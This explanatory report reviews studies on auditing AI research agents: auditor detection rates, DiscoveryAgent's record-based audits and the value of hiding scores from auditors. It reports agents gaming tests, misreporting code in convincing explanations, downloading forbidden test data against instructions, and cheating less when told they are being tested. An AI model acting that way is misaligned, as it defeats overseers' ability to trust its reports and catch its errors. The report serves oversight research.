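The researchers also offered each system 20 data sets of varying difficulty and asked it to choose four. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list, regardless of difficulty, in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly when it saw no earlier results, but the share of its choices from the easiest group rose from 18% to 47% when it could see the best previous score on each data set.

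The last test offered two equally valid metrics and corrupted the test labels so that one of them came out lower. Agent Laboratory tended to choose the metric listed first. When one of the two came first, it reported only that metric in all 20 runs, even when the other would have looked better. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither metric in 16 of 40 runs and used measures such as F1 instead. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system deliberately chose flattering metrics.

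### Reviewing the paper, the logs and the code

The same study measured whether an AI auditor could detect these four failures. For each failure, the researchers assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. They inserted leakage and misuse of metrics by hand because the systems had produced too few examples. The auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the projects from the paper alone and also from the paper with the logs and code.

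| Failure | Caught from the paper alone | False alarms from the paper alone | Caught with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection on test scores | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

Overall accuracy rose from 51%, about the same as guessing, to 74%. With only the paper, the auditor flagged more clean projects for leakage than leaky ones.

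The odds-of-error formula shows how much such an audit helps. Suppose a large gain has a 75% probability of being false. If the auditor reads only the paper, a warning raises that probability to 76% and a clean report lowers it to 74%, so the audit is nearly useless. With the logs and code, a warning raises it to 89% and a clean report lowers it to 48%. This audit is more informative, but a result that passes it is still about as likely to be false as true.

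The 78% detection rate is close to the 80% assumed for d, but the 30% false-alarm rate is a problem for routine use. If two of a night's 100 experiments are faulty, the auditor will flag one or two of them and about 29 sound ones. A warning should therefore lead to a better check rather than automatic rejection.

Reviewers need the code because an agent's description of it may be false. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Fable 5.2 on tasks designed to tempt models into cheating. An automatic grader flagged some of its solutions, but the model's explanations were so convincing that peralice first suspected bugs in the grader. The explanations gave slightly different numbers from the code, and the differences changed what the solutions did.

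### DiscoveryAgent's audits

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) tested auditors on better-organised records. The research system of the same name saves every query, result and version of its code in a fixed structure. A separate audit agent can search these records for the evidence for a claim.

Researchers took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's work on classifying stars and 50 from each of two other systems that had done the same task. They altered 25 claims in each set to make the results look better, and repeated this with five different selections of claims. An auditor using GPT-5.6 Sol found the altered claims with an F1 of 0.965 when it had DiscoveryAgent's records, but 0.268 when it had only the report. An auditor that called every claim false would have scored 0.67, so the auditor with only the report missed most of the altered claims.

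Auditors did worse with the other systems' records, even though those records usually contained the evidence. In the records of a system called Kosmos, one data-coverage figure was 58.7% in a report instead of the correct 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, and the others missed it because the correct number was in a separate file. In the records of an ordinary coding agent, all three auditors missed the removal of a warning that the agent had used the same validation set to choose its model and to measure the final result. Without the warning, readers would not know to expect a selection effect.

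The team also gave eight human reviewers an hour to find planted errors in a paper that described an earlier DiscoveryAgent project. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the saved records and an audit agent to question.

| | Paper and code | Paper, code, records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Findings per reviewer | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 |
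| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 (5%) | 14 of 33 (42%) |

At most one of the four reviewers without the audit agent found a planted error. A supervisor who gives a reviewer an hour with a long program and no other help should therefore assume d is low. Each group had only four people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the audit agent from that of the extra records.

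The reviewers' judgment still mattered. In one session, the audit agent claimed to have found a numerical error, but the reviewer pointed to a figure in the paper that supported the original number. The agent then found that it had confused two quantities and withdrew the claim.

### What makes an auditor independent

Using a different model to audit the author's work should help if the two models make different mistakes, but these experiments did not compare this with having the author's own model do the audit. Queen and colleagues tried three auditors from the GPT-5.6 family. The two lower-tier models came close to the best one on DiscoveryAgent's records and fell further behind on other records, which suggests that good records can partly make up for a weaker auditor.

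How much a second auditor helps depends on how many errors both auditors miss. In this illustration, each auditor misses 22% of errors, as Gemini did with the logs and code, and an error counts as caught if either auditor flags it.

| Errors missed by the first auditor that the second also misses | Errors missed by both |
|---|---|
| 22%, if their mistakes are independent | 5% |
| Half | 11% |
| All | 22% |

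A second auditor also adds false alarms. If each auditor wrongly flags 30% of sound projects, and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them will flag 51% of sound projects. Another agent or a person can also share the author's assumptions, as the Infinity Machine's auditor did with the reversed sorting-network score.

Indirect evidence supports hiding the score from the auditor. The AI Scientist v2 picked the weakest candidate almost half the time when that candidate had the best test score, so a high score can outweigh other evidence when a model judges research.

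Requiring the auditor to reproduce the result can expose errors that comparing the report with the records would miss. DiscoveryAgent had reported that certain genes in immune cells were unusually likely to be suitable drug targets. A scientist and the audit agents repeated the analysis with a single definition of a suitable target and accounted for how much researchers had already studied each gene. Most of the pattern weakened, and only the link with small-molecule drugs held. The original report could have been misleading even if it described its analysis accurately.

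### Planted errors and natural ones

Most of these detection rates come from errors that researchers planted, which may be easier to find than natural ones. An altered claim contradicts the records, so an auditor can catch it by finding the original number. The log-loss of 0.0 in the chatbot contest would have matched its records, so this comparison would not have exposed the error. Queen and colleagues say their test measures whether auditors can find errors in research records, not whether the science is correct.

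The leaks that Luo and colleagues planted were also fairly blatant. In their example, they changed the code to include the test set in the training set, and edited the logs to match. The imputation error in the civil war papers was much subtler. The auditor's instructions described the failure to look for, but a supervisor with a suspicious result rarely knows what kind of error to expect.

With logs and code, the auditor was right about 77% of the time on the two failures that included planted examples and 71% on the other two. Planted examples may be easier to catch, but these were also different kinds of failure, so planting may not be the reason for the gap.

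Audits have also found errors that arose naturally. An audit agent discovered that an earlier run of DiscoveryAgent had downloaded held-out test data for a protein benchmark, despite instructions to avoid it, and identified the round in which this happened. The team restored the version saved after round 5, blocked the relevant web addresses and reran the later rounds. In the gene project, an audit found that DiscoveryAgent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, which made no biological sense. These cases can't be used to calculate a detection rate because nobody knows how many other mistakes the audits missed.

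Agents may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. On one task peralice used, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line reduced the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one task. If the pattern holds more widely, announced audits will underestimate how often an agent cheats in ordinary work, so a supervisor who wants to measure that rate should not tell the agent which results will be audited.
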